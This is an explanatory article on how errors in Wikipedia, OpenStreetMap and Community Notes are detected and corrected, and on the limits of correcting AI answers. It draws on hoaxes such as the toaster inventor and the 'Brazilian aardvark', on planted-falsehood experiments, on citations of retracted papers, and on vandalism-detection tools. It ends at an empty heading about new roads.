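# Who Notices and Corrects Errors in Maps, Encyclopedias, Community Notes and AI Answers

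## How does an error in shared information get corrected?

Error correction in shared information means finding and fixing false statements in material that many people consult but no single party has a duty to keep accurate. Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit, and OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers draw, both depend on it. On the social network X, users write Community Notes, short sourced corrections that appear under a post once raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. People now ask AI systems many of the same questions, but readers have far less power to correct an AI answer, which is the text that a chatbot or AI search feature writes in reply.

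A correction takes five steps. Someone notices the error, someone reports it, someone verifies the report, someone with the power to change the text repairs it, and the repair reaches the copies. A Wikipedia reader who spots a wrong date and knows the right one can do the first four alone in a minute. When the error is harder to see, those steps may fall to different people.

### The inventor of the toaster

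On 6 February 2012 a university lecturer warned his class against using Wikipedia as a source. He said a friend of his had named himself on the site as the inventor of the toaster. The students considered correcting the article, but one of them, Alex, instead replaced the false name with that of the friend sitting next to him, Alan MacMasters, and the article now claimed that MacMasters had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. A year later Alex created a separate article about the fictional inventor, using a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian. According to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters* (2022), more than a dozen books went on to name MacMasters as the inventor, a Scottish government website listed the toaster among the nation's inventions, and a primary school held a day of activities in his memory.

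In July 2022 Adam, a 15-year-old in Kent, thought the photograph looked edited. He wrote about it on a Reddit forum devoted to Wikipedia vandalism. Members of another forum, Wikipediocracy, passed the story on, and in less than 24 hours Wikipedia's editors had nominated the article for deletion. Within a week it carried a "hoax" label. In September the editors replaced it with a link to a page about hoaxes.

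The first step, noticing the error, took almost the whole decade. Many people look at a page, or even edit it, without noticing what is wrong with it. In *On Trusting Wikipedia*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2009) recounts how Dan Tynan added an invented fact to the biography of a technology executive. The sentence stayed up for three months and through nearly 200 edits before anyone removed it.

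An error can persist after people notice it. The students knew from the first day that the claim was false, but none of them told Wikipedia. Adam did speak up, but on a site that had no control over the article, and his report reached Wikipedia only because strangers passed it on. A *correction channel* is a way for someone outside the provider to report an error and have it acted on. The channel is public if other people can see the report and what came of it.

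Checking the sources could easily have failed too. Newspapers repeated Alex's inventions, and he then cited those newspapers in the article. "I would cite them, and they would become fact," he told the BBC. Heather Ford of the University of Technology Sydney calls this circular referencing. A careful editor who followed the footnotes would have found respectable publications that supported the article's claims, but their writers had taken those claims from the article itself.

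The fourth step, repair, was quick here because Wikipedia's volunteers can change any article once they agree it is wrong. With an AI answer, an outsider is most likely to get stuck at this step, because they can send a complaint but cannot edit the text.

That leaves the copies. The *source* is the place where people maintain a fact, and a *copy* is any product that reuses it. A repair at the source does nothing to a printed book. Nor does a copy have to endorse an error to pass it on. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), a paper on how false claims travel through AI-written text, proposes a measure for this. An article scores 1 if the complete false claim appears in it and the article does not explicitly reject the claim, and 0 otherwise:

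$$U = P(1 - R)$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the claim is present and $R$ is 1 if the article rejects it. An article that adopts the toaster story scores 1. So does one that attributes the story to somebody ("MacMasters is said to have...") and leaves the matter open, since the next writer can still take the claim from it. An article that repeats the story to debunk it scores 0. Corrections can spread the same way. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact found that some chatbots gave correct answers about false stories by referring to Full Fact's own articles, once those were online.

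### What "nobody owns" means

In 2020 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, stated on its home page that no single person or company owns a Wikipedia article. Its *Terms of Use* describe the foundation as a hosting provider that takes no editorial role and does not guarantee that anything on the site is true. It steps in only rarely, for instance to comply with the law or to deal with an urgent threat of serious harm. Users are legally responsible for their own edits. When the BBC asked about the toaster hoax, the foundation replied that volunteers generally deal with hoaxes, which are outside its "remit".

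The terms also make the fifth step hard. Contributors license their text under Creative Commons BY-SA 4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt it, even commercially, if they give credit and share any adaptation under the same licence. Contributors also agree not to revoke the licence, so an author who finds their own mistake can fix the article but cannot recall existing copies.

OpenStreetMap has a similar arrangement with fewer staff. According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *FAQ*, the foundation exists to "support but not control" the project. It owns the servers but, according to one of its older pages, not the data, which it offers to everyone on the same terms under the Open Database Licence. The foundation has three contractors and one employee, an engineer who looks after the systems, which is too few people to check a map of the world.

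Community Notes run on X's platform, but X states that the notes do not represent its viewpoint and that its teams cannot edit them. It publishes the algorithm that determines which notes appear, along with the data, so that outsiders can audit both. With an AI system, by contrast, one company controls the model and decides how to change it, and nobody outside the company can edit an answer.

Owning the servers is therefore different from having a duty to correct errors. *Accountability* refers to that duty, under which a named party must respond to a complaint, give reasons, and face a consequence for failing to. By that standard, nobody was accountable for the toaster. Wikipedia blocked Alex's account for planting the error, but no one faced a penalty for leaving it up. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* that the site's openness means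 no individual contributor is accountable for any specific claim. Volunteers can still correct errors, but they first have to learn of them. In this case, volunteers with no duty to act labelled the hoax within a week of hearing about it.

### Measuring the delay

*Detection latency* is the time from when an error appears to when someone first notices it. *Correction latency* is the time from when the error appears to when readers no longer see it uncorrected, so it includes the detection latency. For the toaster error, the detection latency was about ten years and five months, not counting the students who were in on the joke, and the correction latency was about a week longer.

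A program called RetractionBot marks Wikipedia citations of papers that journals have withdrawn, but it puts the mark mainly in the reference list at the foot of the article. Because many readers never look there, Shi and colleagues counted only the removal of the citation or a visible warning in the main text as a correction.

Latency alone says little about harm. *Exposure* is the number of times people see an error before its correction, and for a page with steady traffic it is a simple product:

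$$\text{exposure} = \text{views per day} \times \text{correction latency in days}$$

If people open a page 1,000 times a day, an error that lasts 4 minutes reaches about 3 readers (1,000 × 4/1,440). An error that lasts 1,344 days, the median that Shi and colleagues estimated for citations of retracted papers, reaches about 1.3 million.

How many people see an error depends as much on the page's traffic as on how long the error lasts. The survey *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018) reports that hoax articles on Wikipedia drew a median of 3 views a day, while 1% of them drew at least 100. At 3 views a day, a hoax would get only about 4,000 views in 1,344 days, which the busier page collects in four days. Page views can overstate or understate how many people saw an error. Shi and colleagues counted more than 250 million views of articles that cited retracted papers without a warning,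 but they point out that not every viewer will have reached the citation in question. Views of the source also leave out everyone who met the error in a copy, such as the schoolchildren who painted slices of toast.

### The errors that nobody found

Published correction times often understate how long errors last, because researchers can only time the corrections that happened. Suppose someone plants 100 errors and watches them for two days, and readers find and fix 40. The median correction time for those 40 is 2 hours, but the median lifespan of all 100 errors is more than two days, because 60 were still there when the study ended.

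In November and December 2007, Magnus inserted small falsehoods, which he called fibs, into Wikipedia articles about philosophers. Of the 36 fibs, editors reverted 15 (a revert restores an earlier version of the page), flagged 3 as doubtful and left 18 alone. The claim that a wild dog had mauled the young Kierkegaard lasted two minutes. The claim that Kant's friends passed his poems around in manuscript was still there when the test ended. Magnus's raw data, in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, give a median time of about 2 hours and 20 minutes for the 18 fibs that editors reverted or flagged.

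Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, reported the experiment to a readership of academic publishers. He gave a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes and said that editors had corrected only a third to a half of the fibs within 48 hours. Both statements are fair, but people will remember the first, which is badly misleading by itself. Magnus's adjusted count of corrected fibs, allowing for those that editors found only through his other edits, was 10 out of 28. Since 64% remained after 48 hours, the true median was longer than 48 hours. Nobody can say how much longer, because Magnus then removed the remaining fibs himself.

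One entry in his data shows how arbitrary such a cut-off is. The claim that David Hume wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol is recorded as "not fixed" because it had not yet been fixed at the cut-off. About 52 hours after the claim was added, someone else vandalized part of the article with obscenities. The editor who cleaned up that vandalism noticed the Hume claim as a result and flagged it two minutes later.

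Survival analysis is a family of statistical methods that can account for errors still uncorrected when a study ends. It treats each of these errors as having lasted at least as long as it was observed, and uses all the cases to estimate what share of errors remains uncorrected after any given time. Shi and colleagues used this method to study 762 citations. Editors had corrected 484 of them when data collection ended in October 2024, and 278 were still in place. Leaving out those 278 would have understated the median time to correction.

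Survival analysis cannot cover errors that the researcher doesn't know about. Magnus had a complete list because he had written the fibs himself. Shi and colleagues had one because an outside database, Retraction Watch, records withdrawn papers. Studies of hoaxes usually have no such list. The 2018 survey repeats a well-known result by Kumar and colleagues, that editors flag 90% of hoax articles within an hour of a first check and that about 1% last more than a year. But *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) notes that this 2016 work drew on *known* hoaxes. The Alan MacMasters article was three years old by then and still undetected, so it could not have been in the sample. The 1% is a share of the hoaxes that somebody eventually caught, and the share of all hoaxes that last more than a year may be much higher. Kumar and colleagues also found that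 the longer a hoax goes undetected, the more likely it is to stay undetected.

### Four kinds of error

Who is likely to notice an error depends on how it got there. Vandalism, an edit made to cause damage or get a laugh, is the easiest to notice because the edit itself looks suspicious. Wikipedia's volunteers and software *patrol* the site, systematically checking new edits. Finding one bad edit often leads to finding others. In 2004 Alex Halavais planted 13 false claims from a single account, and all 13 were gone within three hours because a user who had spotted some of them checked the account's other edits. Magnus calls this an association effect.

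A contributor who makes an honest mistake believes what they write and may add it as part of a useful edit, so a patroller sees nothing odd about the edit or the person. A reader who knows the subject will probably be the first to notice the error, but on an obscure page that reader may not come along for years.

A page can also go out of date without anyone editing it. Shi and colleagues examined 845 citations that needed repair and found that editors had added 608 of them before the journal withdrew the cited paper. Patrolling new edits cannot catch this kind of error, because no new edit caused it. The news has to come from outside, for example from a neighbour who sees that a shop on the map has closed, or from a program that compares citations with a list of retractions.

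Fabrication is the hardest kind of error to see because it looks like real information. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) compared 311 hoax articles with genuine ones and found that the hoaxes follow Wikipedia's guidelines and usual structure. In its comparison of average sentence and word lengths, the median was 9.4 for the genuine articles and 9.5 for the hoaxes. Readers can't identify a hoax by its style, so someone has to check the content, unless a photograph happens to expose it. An error can also change from one kind to another. Alex's first edit was vandalism and his article was a fabrication, but the journalists who repeated it made an honest mistake.

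AI systems fabricate information without anyone intending it. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a paper on these so-called hallucinations, cites evidence that even the best tools produce some false statements however people use them, and warns that users may mistake the output for a traditional source. Each false statement appears to one person, who asked because they did not know the answer. Patrollers have no list of new edits where they could find it.

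## How long do errors last on Wikipedia, and who finds them?

Wikipedia has a list of new edits that anyone can read. Every article also has a history page that stores each version since the first, with the time of the edit and a name or other identifier for whoever made it. A visitor can compare two versions to see which words changed. Reverting an edit takes a click or two, so undoing damage is usually less work than doing it. The bad version stays in the history for others to inspect.

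Most of Wikipedia's defences work by checking this stream of edits. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a 2025 research plan, sorts them by speed. Filters block some bad edits before publication, programs revert others within seconds, and patrolling volunteers catch more within minutes. The rest remain until somebody happens to find them, perhaps years later. The data rarely show how an editor found a bad edit, so researchers use the time it took to be corrected to distinguish patrolling from chance discovery.

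### The path of a new edit

Edits first go through filters. The main one, AbuseFilter, compares each edit with rules written by volunteers, and two lists block known spam links and unwanted page titles. The rules are coarse, so they stop a vandal who keeps adding the same phrase but don't catch a plausible wrong date. A newer feature, Edit Check, is meant to help writers, for instance by asking for a citation when they add a claim.

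On English Wikipedia, a program called ClueBot NG uses machine learning to estimate how likely a published edit is to be vandalism. If the estimate passes a threshold, the bot reverts the edit, often within seconds. Nine Wikipedia communities have built bots of this kind. A lower threshold would catch more vandalism but also revert more good-faith edits. Early figures from the Wikimedia Foundation suggest that people reverse about 10% of the bots' reverts, though some of those people may be vandals restoring their own edits.

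ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker studied these outages and found that damaging edits took almost twice as long to revert while the bot was off. Editors at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages but eventually got to the rest, so the bot mainly made reverts faster.

Human patrollers make the next check by watching the recent-changes feed, which they can narrow to, for example, edits by new accounts or edits that software rates as probably damaging. On a busy wiki, the feed moves too fast to read unaided. Wikipedia's guide to cleaning up vandalism describes Huggle, a program that sorts edits by predicted level of vandalism and lets the user revert one with a single click. Because Huggle lets people review edits so quickly, English Wikipedia reserves it for editors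 with a special permission.

Other editors keep watchlists, which show them every change to the articles they follow. A patroller has to judge an edit mostly by how it looks, but someone who has followed the Kant article for years may know that a claim about his poetry is wrong. Watchlists only catch such an error if someone with that knowledge follows the article and checks the list in time. Nobody objected to the Kant fib during Magnus's 2007 test.

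The share of edits that get reviewed varies a great deal between languages. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia Patrolling Measurement* (2025) found that 68% of the October 2024 edits on Swedish Wikipedia remained unreviewed. Most of these had a low risk score, so this may matter little. German and Polish Wikipedia looked more worrying, because a noticeable share of their unreviewed edits had elevated risk scores.

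German Wikipedia also reviews newcomers' edits before publishing them. Under a system called Flagged Revisions, adopted in 2008, readers normally see the latest version that a trusted editor has approved. *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2023) reviews a study by Chau Tran and colleagues of 17 language editions that introduced the system. The researchers concluded that it was very effective at hiding poor edits and found little evidence that it drove contributors away. One reader of the review objected that editions configure the software differently and that Finnish Wikipedia, for example, reviews edits after they appear.

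On Russian Wikipedia in 2023, Bayer notes, the median edit by an unregistered user waited more than 13 days for review. The review rule delays both vandalism and readers' corrections of errors already on the page, so it can shorten the life of new errors but lengthen the life of old ones. English Wikipedia uses a similar lock on only a small percentage of its pages.

If an error gets past all of this, a reader who knows better has to catch it. That reader can change the text or raise the problem on the talk page, a discussion page attached to each article. Editors can also add a warning template, such as "citation needed" after a sentence or a banner across the top of the article. A template leaves the error in place but warns readers about it, so it ends the correction latency. Anyone can see a talk-page complaint and whether somebody acted on it, but nobody has to act.

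### Articles about living people

For about four months in 2005, Wikipedia's biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations. Wikipedia has since adopted a stricter policy for living people, which requires editors to remove a contentious claim immediately, without waiting for a discussion, if it has no source or a poor one. These removals are exempt from the usual limit on repeated reverts. Doubtful claims on other subjects can stay up for years with a "citation needed" label.

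People who find errors in articles about themselves can write on the article's talk page, post on a noticeboard that experienced editors watch for such cases, or email a team of volunteers who answer in confidence. Any edit that results from an email still appears in the article's public history. American law largely shields the Wikimedia Foundation from liability for what users write, so these routes are often more practical than suing it.

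Bad edits to such pages tend to come in bursts. *Editorial governance under pressure*, a 2026 study of US politicians' articles during the 2024 election, combined software estimates of how likely edits were to be reverted with hand-labelling of more than 1,700 edits. The number of edits and their estimated risk of being reverted both rose sharply around major political events, when many readers were presumably looking the politicians up.

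### Damage that lasts minutes

In 2007 Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues at the University of Minnesota combined Wikipedia's edit history with estimates of page traffic. They estimated that 0.37% of page views, or about 1 in 270, showed a damaged article. They identified damage by the reverts that followed it, so the estimate excludes errors that nobody had reverted.

Wikipedia gets about 508 million views a day, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026). If the 2007 rate of damaged views still held, which is a large assumption, about 1.9 million of those views would be of damaged articles.

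The best-known figure for how quickly editors fix errors on Wikipedia comes from a small study by an editor named Cobb, published in June 2009 in The Signpost, the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers. Cobb picked 100 random articles, searched each one's edit history for the most recent clear case of vandalism, and checked when it was repaired. This produced 25 cases. Editors had corrected 23 of them, in a median time of 4 minutes. The other two were still there when Cobb found them, and including them raises the median to 5 minutes.

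Fifteen of the 25 cases lasted less than ten minutes, but one lasted 106 days. Cobb fitted the times with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of vandalism still on the page after $t$ minutes is

$$S(t) = \left(\frac{t_0}{t}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $t_0$ is the shortest time to which the curve applies. Cobb estimated $\alpha$ at between 0.25 and 0.40. With $\alpha = 0.3$, waiting ten times as long only halves the share that remains. For any $\alpha$ up to 1 the distribution has no finite mean, which is why Cobb reported the median and called averages meaningless here. The sample shows the problem well. The 23 corrected cases lasted just over five days on average, and almost 90% of that total comes from the 106-day case.

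More vandalism disappeared in the first minute or two than Cobb's curve predicted. He attributed the excess to patrollers watching the recent-changes feed, and the slower removals to ordinary readers and editors who came across the damage later.

Other editors criticized the sampling soon after publication. Cobb should have sampled edits instead of articles, because his method gave a heavily vandalized page no more weight than a quiet one. He had also counted only the latest clear case of vandalism in each article, so he would have missed a subtle falsehood from a year earlier if someone had since added an obscenity. The first problem probably made vandalism look longer-lived than it was and the second made it look shorter-lived, but the 25 cases can't show which effect was larger.

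Recent measurements are hard to compare with this one. In *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026) studied newcomers to English Wikipedia who wrote to a volunteer mentor between 2021 and 2026. Among the newcomers' edits that other people reverted within 48 hours, the median time to reversion was 105 minutes. That is much longer than 4 minutes, but it doesn't show that Wikipedia has become slower, because people who ask a mentor for help are probably making honest mistakes, which take longer to recognize than obscenities.

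The definition of vandalism can also limit how long it appears to last. The Wikimedia Foundation planned to test Automoderator, its newer anti-vandalism bot, using a working definition that counts an edit as vandalism only if a different editor reverts it within 12 hours. Under that definition, the median time to revert cannot exceed 12 hours, however long other vandalism lasts. In early 2026, the foundation's staff were still working out how to calculate time to revert as a measure of moderators' workload.

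A much larger count from May 2026 has no such cut-off. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, a working file on the foundation's task tracker, xcollazo counted 467 million edits since 2001 that somebody later undid by restoring an earlier version. About 55% of the reverts came within 48 hours and 13% after more than a year.

The count behind the 13% figure covers all of the foundation's wikis, including small dictionaries where 99% of the reverts came in a later month than the edit. A person who restores a very old version of a page also undoes every edit made since, including good ones. On one day in February 2011, reverts on English Wikipedia undid more than 321,000 edits from earlier months, which looks more like a bulk operation than error correction. The figure therefore doesn't show that 13% of errors last over a year. On the larger wikis, most reverts come within 48 hours, according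 to another note from the Wikimedia Foundation.

### Falsehoods planted as tests

Magnus's fibs about philosophers were harder to spot than obscenities, and in 2007 editors corrected only a third to a half of them within 48 hours. Editors reverted or flagged 18 fibs in that test, 16 in the first nine hours and only 2 in the remaining 39, so a fib that lasted nine hours was unlikely to be caught during the rest of the test.

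Magnus's notes also suggest why editors removed the fibs. One fib claimed that Michel Foucault painted his mother and the Eiffel Tower in art therapy. An editor removed it after three minutes and sent a standard warning about adding content without a reliable source. Another editor deleted an invented nickname for Martin Heidegger because it gave "undue weight to trivial assertion". Neither editor said that the claim was false. Each could reject the claim as unsourced or trivial without knowing anything about the philosopher. A fib with a footnote to a real book might well have lasted longer.

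Editors caught some of the fibs by following a trail of edits. Magnus had tried not to leave one, but Anderson reports that editors on vandal patrol still fixed 20–25% of the fibs. One patroller removed three in a row, on Carl Hempel, Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas, each about 43 minutes after Magnus had inserted it.

In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, Magnus (2023) repeated his earlier test using the same false claims, word for word. Between July and November 2022 he inserted 33 of them, one at a time and from various network addresses. Editors corrected 12 (36%) within 48 hours, the same percentage as his adjusted result from 2007.

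With only 33 fibs, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%, so Wikipedia may have become noticeably better or worse without the test showing it. Magnus (2023) recalls in *It took me years to write it*, a blog post on the repeat, the computer scientist Jim Hendler's point that Wikipedia had changed its culture and practices to address some of the early worries. Those changes did not obviously help editors catch inconspicuous, unsourced falsehoods within two days.

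English Wikipedia gives new articles an extra check by putting them in a queue for reviewers. This may explain why editors caught most of the known hoaxes in Kumar and colleagues' 2016 study so early. Once a reviewer accepts an article, it leaves the queue and doesn't routinely return.

Planting errors means lying to readers who have not agreed to be part of an experiment. Magnus limited the harm by choosing articles about dead philosophers, making no false claims about their ideas, and removing any errors that remained after 48 hours.

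Unlike Magnus, Gregory Kohs let his experiment run for months after planting misinformation in 30 articles. According to *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015), the false information lasted for weeks or months in 63% of cases. One false claim was that Ecuadorian students led hiking tours of the Galápagos in three-piece suits. The longer experiment allowed Kohs to study long-lasting errors, which Magnus could not do, but it also exposed more readers to them. On a page with 1,000 views a day, an error gets 2,000 views in 48 hours and 90,000 in three months. Deleting it at the end doesn't help anyone who has already copied it.

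Planting errors to test Wikipedia also takes up time that volunteers could have spent on real errors. In the 2007 test, one editor undid a fib about John Stuart Mill and then two more from the same address. About an hour and a half later, Magnus put a different fib into the Mill article to test the editor's diligence. The editor removed it after two hours and sent a "final warning". Anderson also expected more tests of this kind to provoke harsher and faster reactions, which would begin to change the behavior being measured.

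Alex Halavais's earlier fibs included a claim that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse for four years, which Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) called "deviously subtle". The claim was false when he typed it, and it arrived as an edit that somebody could inspect. Planting false claims doesn't show what happens to sentences that were correct when written but became wrong later.

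### Text that goes bad while nobody edits it

Researchers can use retracted papers to study how long errors last on Wikipedia without deceiving anyone, because journals announce retraction dates. Shi and colleagues found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia, of which 71.6% needed repair. These lasted a median of 1,344 days (3.68 years), counted from the first day when the paper had been retracted and the citation was on the page.

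The delay depended heavily on the field. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences, about two years in the social sciences (from a small sample), about five years in the health sciences, and more than seven years in the life sciences. The delay in the health sciences is worrying because many people look up medical questions on Wikipedia, and it occurred even though the site has an organized group of volunteers for medicine. Shi and colleagues suspect a maintenance backlog. Journals often retract papers years after editors cite them, and volunteers can't keep rechecking every source that was once acceptable.

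Most of the gap between four minutes and 3.68 years exists because patrollers check new edits, and editors had added most of the problem citations before journals retracted the papers. A retraction doesn't change the Wikipedia article that cites the paper, so nothing appears in the recent-changes feed or on watchlists, and ClueBot NG has no edit to score.

Editors added the other 237 after the retraction, with no warning in the text. These did pass through the stream, but they probably looked like good edits because each cited a scholarly paper. Shi and colleagues suggest that some editors worked from PDFs saved before the retraction, or copied the reference from another publication, and so never saw the notice on the journal's website. Cobb collected only damage that one person could recognize as vandalism while skimming an article's history. His median and the retraction median therefore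 describe different kinds of error, and neither shows how long a typical Wikipedia error lasts.

RetractionBot helps Wikipedia editors find citations to retracted papers. It downloads the Retraction Watch database, compares it with the papers that Wikipedia cites, and adds a warning to the citation for any match. The warning is an edit, so the retraction now shows up in the article's history. An editor still has to decide whether to delete the citation, rewrite the sentence or tell readers about the retraction.

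Shi and colleagues estimated that editors corrected citations flagged by a bot at 2.34 times the rate of comparable unflagged ones, the strongest association in their analysis. They treated each citation as unflagged until the bot's warning and as flagged afterwards. A citation has to remain uncorrected long enough for the bot to reach it, so counting its whole lifetime as flagged would have made flagging look linked to slower correction. The study was observational, and flagged citations may differ from the others in ways the model left out. The bot had flagged only 59% of the citations in the sample.

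Editors also acted faster when the retracted paper was free to read (1.68 times the rate) or when the article had described it as disputed from the start (1.63 times), which showed people where to look. They were slower with papers that other researchers had cited heavily, perhaps because these seem too authoritative to challenge. The number of people who had edited the page made no significant difference. For retracted papers, this seems to contradict the popular idea that mistakes in open projects get spotted if enough people see the text.

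Laura Kurek, a University of Michigan researcher who studies Wikipedia's editors, told Retraction Watch that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million papers Wikipedia cites. "Wikipedia eventually gets it right," she said, though she thought the delay was substantial. Shi replied that the percentage is low mostly because retractions are rare in science. Shi has the stronger argument, because a low rate means that a randomly chosen citation is unlikely to be retracted, but doesn't measure how well Wikipedia deals with a source after it is retracted. "Eventually" is also generous, since 33% of the problem citations were still uncorrected when the study ended, including one that had gone uncorrected for more than 16 years.

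Most facts have no equivalent of Retraction Watch, but a program can still look for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself. The Signpost (2025) describes one called CLAIRE, which uses a language model. It picks out a claim, retrieves related passages from other articles, and shows any apparent contradiction to a person. In a test with experienced editors, those using CLAIRE found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time. Its developers estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts on English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Like RetractionBot, CLAIRE checks text already on the page, so it can find errors that were missed when they were added, but it cannot find a false claim that every article repeats.

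### The Brazilian aardvark

In July 2008, as a private joke, a 17-year-old student edited the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark". According to Wikipedia's account, the nickname stayed in the article for six years and spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers and books from a few university presses. The Wikipedia article then cited one of those newspapers as a source for the nickname. The news site Inverse, in an article about the toaster hoax, calls this loop "citogenesis" and refers readers to an xkcd comic about it.

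Patrollers deleted the Foucault fib because it had no source. The coati's invented nickname had none at first either, but once a newspaper had copied it from Wikipedia, an editor could cite the newspaper as a respectable source. Patrollers then had less reason to object to the claim than on the day it was made up. The longer an error stays on Wikipedia, the more chances people usually have to notice it, but in this case the extra years made the error harder to recognize because it gained a citation.

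Anyone who doubts the nickname can use the edit history to find when it was added and compare that date with the dates of the cited sources. If every source is later than July 2008, the newspapers may have taken the nickname from Wikipedia. But someone has to doubt it first, and a newspaper citation tends to reassure readers. Nicknames are especially awkward because a made-up one becomes real if enough people use it, and a fair number of people were using this one by the time the joke came out.

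## How do errors in maps get found and fixed?

Most claims on a map concern something physical, such as whether a bridge is standing, so people can check them with a visit or a recent aerial photograph. They don't have to compare dates and footnotes, as a sceptic does to test the coati's nickname. But somebody has to be in the right place. Hardly anyone outside the district can tell whether a footpath in Malaysia is open, whereas a reader anywhere can correct a date in the encyclopedia article on Kant.

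Most map errors are probably details that were correct when drawn but became wrong later, when a council moved a junction or a flood destroyed a bridge. As with the retracted papers on Wikipedia, there is no bad edit for a patroller to catch. Locals are the most likely to notice these changes, but they seldom open a map of the area because they already know their way around.

Visiting a place doesn't settle every question about how to map it. When two countries claim the same territory, each can call the other's version of the border an error. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Data Working Group*, a page about the volunteers who handle such disputes, says that one side is bound to be disappointed.

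### From a changeset to a ban

OpenStreetMap stores the world as points, lines and groups of these, each with tags such as "place=city". The edits that a mapper uploads together form a *changeset*, usually with a short comment explaining them. The site publishes every change immediately and relies on volunteers to check each other's work, an approach that OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018) calls "soft security". Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022) noted in *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* that the project ran no automatic vandalism detection, so it had no equivalent of Wikipedia's ClueBot NG at the time.

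Someone who spots an error but doesn't want to edit can leave a note, a public message pinned to a place on the map. It might say that a shop has closed or that a road is now one-way. Local mappers can look for notes near them, and any mapper who reads a note can fix the map and close the note, but nobody is required to respond.

Volunteers have also built tools for reviewing edits. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vandalism detection* lists OSMCha, which flags suspicious changesets for people to inspect, and a feed of new contributors in any chosen area, which lets mappers monitor newcomers in their own town. The warning signs include new accounts, large numbers of deletions and edits scattered over a wide area, though according to the guide none of these means anything alone. A simple rule in OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vandalism* flags any changeset that deletes more than 1,000 objects. It would catch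 someone who deleted a whole city, but it would also flag a volunteer undoing a bad import and miss a vandal who split the deletions across several changesets.

A reviewer who finds an odd edit should normally assume good faith, ask the mapper about it and wait 24 to 48 hours for a reply. Reviewers usually ask in the discussion attached to the changeset, which anyone can read and join. If the edit is obscene or plainly malicious, the reviewer reverts it first and asks afterwards. Reverting is harder than on Wikipedia. The simple tools work only if nobody has since changed the same objects, and a clumsy revert can do more damage.

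If talking fails, the reviewer can email the Data Working Group, whose page lists 25 members. Members can block an account for between an hour and ten years, but most of their blocks are "0-hour" blocks, where the mapper only has to read a message before editing again. This is useful with people who never noticed the comments on their changesets. The group can also hide offensive notes and remove data from the public history, mainly when somebody has copied it from a copyrighted map.

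The list of blocks is public. A mapper who objects to a decision can ask for a different member of the group to review it, and can then complain to the foundation's board, which can overrule the group. This makes the group somewhat accountable for how it treats mappers, but it doesn't give drivers the right to have a wrong road fixed by a set date.

The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Data Working Group 2018 Q3 Case Report* counts 346 cases between July and September 2018, or just under four a day. About 5,000 people were editing the map each day at the time, so very few edits led to a case. The most common complaint was "spam or poor mapping", and the most common response was advice. The group had just gained an online reporting form, so the total is hard to compare with earlier quarters. No later quarterly count is easy to find, and the group's index of minutes and reports stops at 2023.

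### Looking for vandals

Nobody seems to have estimated how often people see a damaged part of OpenStreetMap, as Priedhorsky and colleagues did for Wikipedia. Researchers have concentrated on detecting vandalism instead. In *Towards Automatic Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, Neis, Goetz and Zipf (2012) analyzed known cases and built a prototype that scored edits by fixed rules, using tests adapted from tools for other websites. The rules were based on, for example, how much the user had mapped before and whether OpenStreetMap's documentation listed the tags. Tempelmeier and Demidova call setting such rules by hand "tedious and error-prone".

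In *Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap*, Neis (2017) describes inspecting roughly 1,200 changesets himself. Most were by new contributors who had deleted objects or added fictitious ones for Pokémon Go, a phone game in which false map features could give players an advantage. Between 5 January and 12 February 2017, he commented on 283 of the changesets. He classed 45% of these as vandalism-related and found that someone had already reverted 24% without mentioning it in the discussion.

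Neis chose edits that looked suspicious and commented on a quarter of them. The 45% is the share of that quarter that was vandalism. Vandalism made up about 11% of all the edits he inspected, but because he selected suspicious ones, neither figure is OpenStreetMap's overall vandalism rate. He doesn't report how long reversions took, so his study can't be compared with Cobb's. He did find that volunteers were duplicating each other's work, and he recommended building a shared review tool into the site.

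Only 20 of the people whose edits he questioned replied, along with about 50 other mappers. Every reply arrived within 24 hours. If a reviewer has heard nothing after a day, waiting a second day probably won't bring a reply and mostly keeps a doubtful edit on the map.

Tempelmeier and Demidova replaced the hand-written rules with a neural network called Ovid. They trained it on more than 18,000 cases of vandalism identified from five years of reverts. Ovid combines information about the changeset, its author's past activity and each edit, and it learns how much weight to give each edit. This helps when a vandal hides one offensive street name among fifty harmless changes. Across two sets of real data, Ovid was on average 5.41 percentage points more accurate than existing methods.

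The author's history contributed a lot to that result. A vandal could get around it by keeping an account active for months, though most don't have the patience. A more basic limitation is that Ovid learned from reverts. Its examples of vandalism were all ones that somebody had caught, so it may be no better than people at finding the kind they miss.

In 2020 Truong, Touya and De Runz built a detector for vandalized buildings that worked well in the regions that supplied its training data but less well in unfamiliar ones. This is unsurprising, since a huge untagged building might be an ordinary warehouse in one place and a prank in another. Places with few active mappers would benefit most from automatic detection, but they probably produce the fewest reverts for a program to learn from.

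### How long a new road takes to appear

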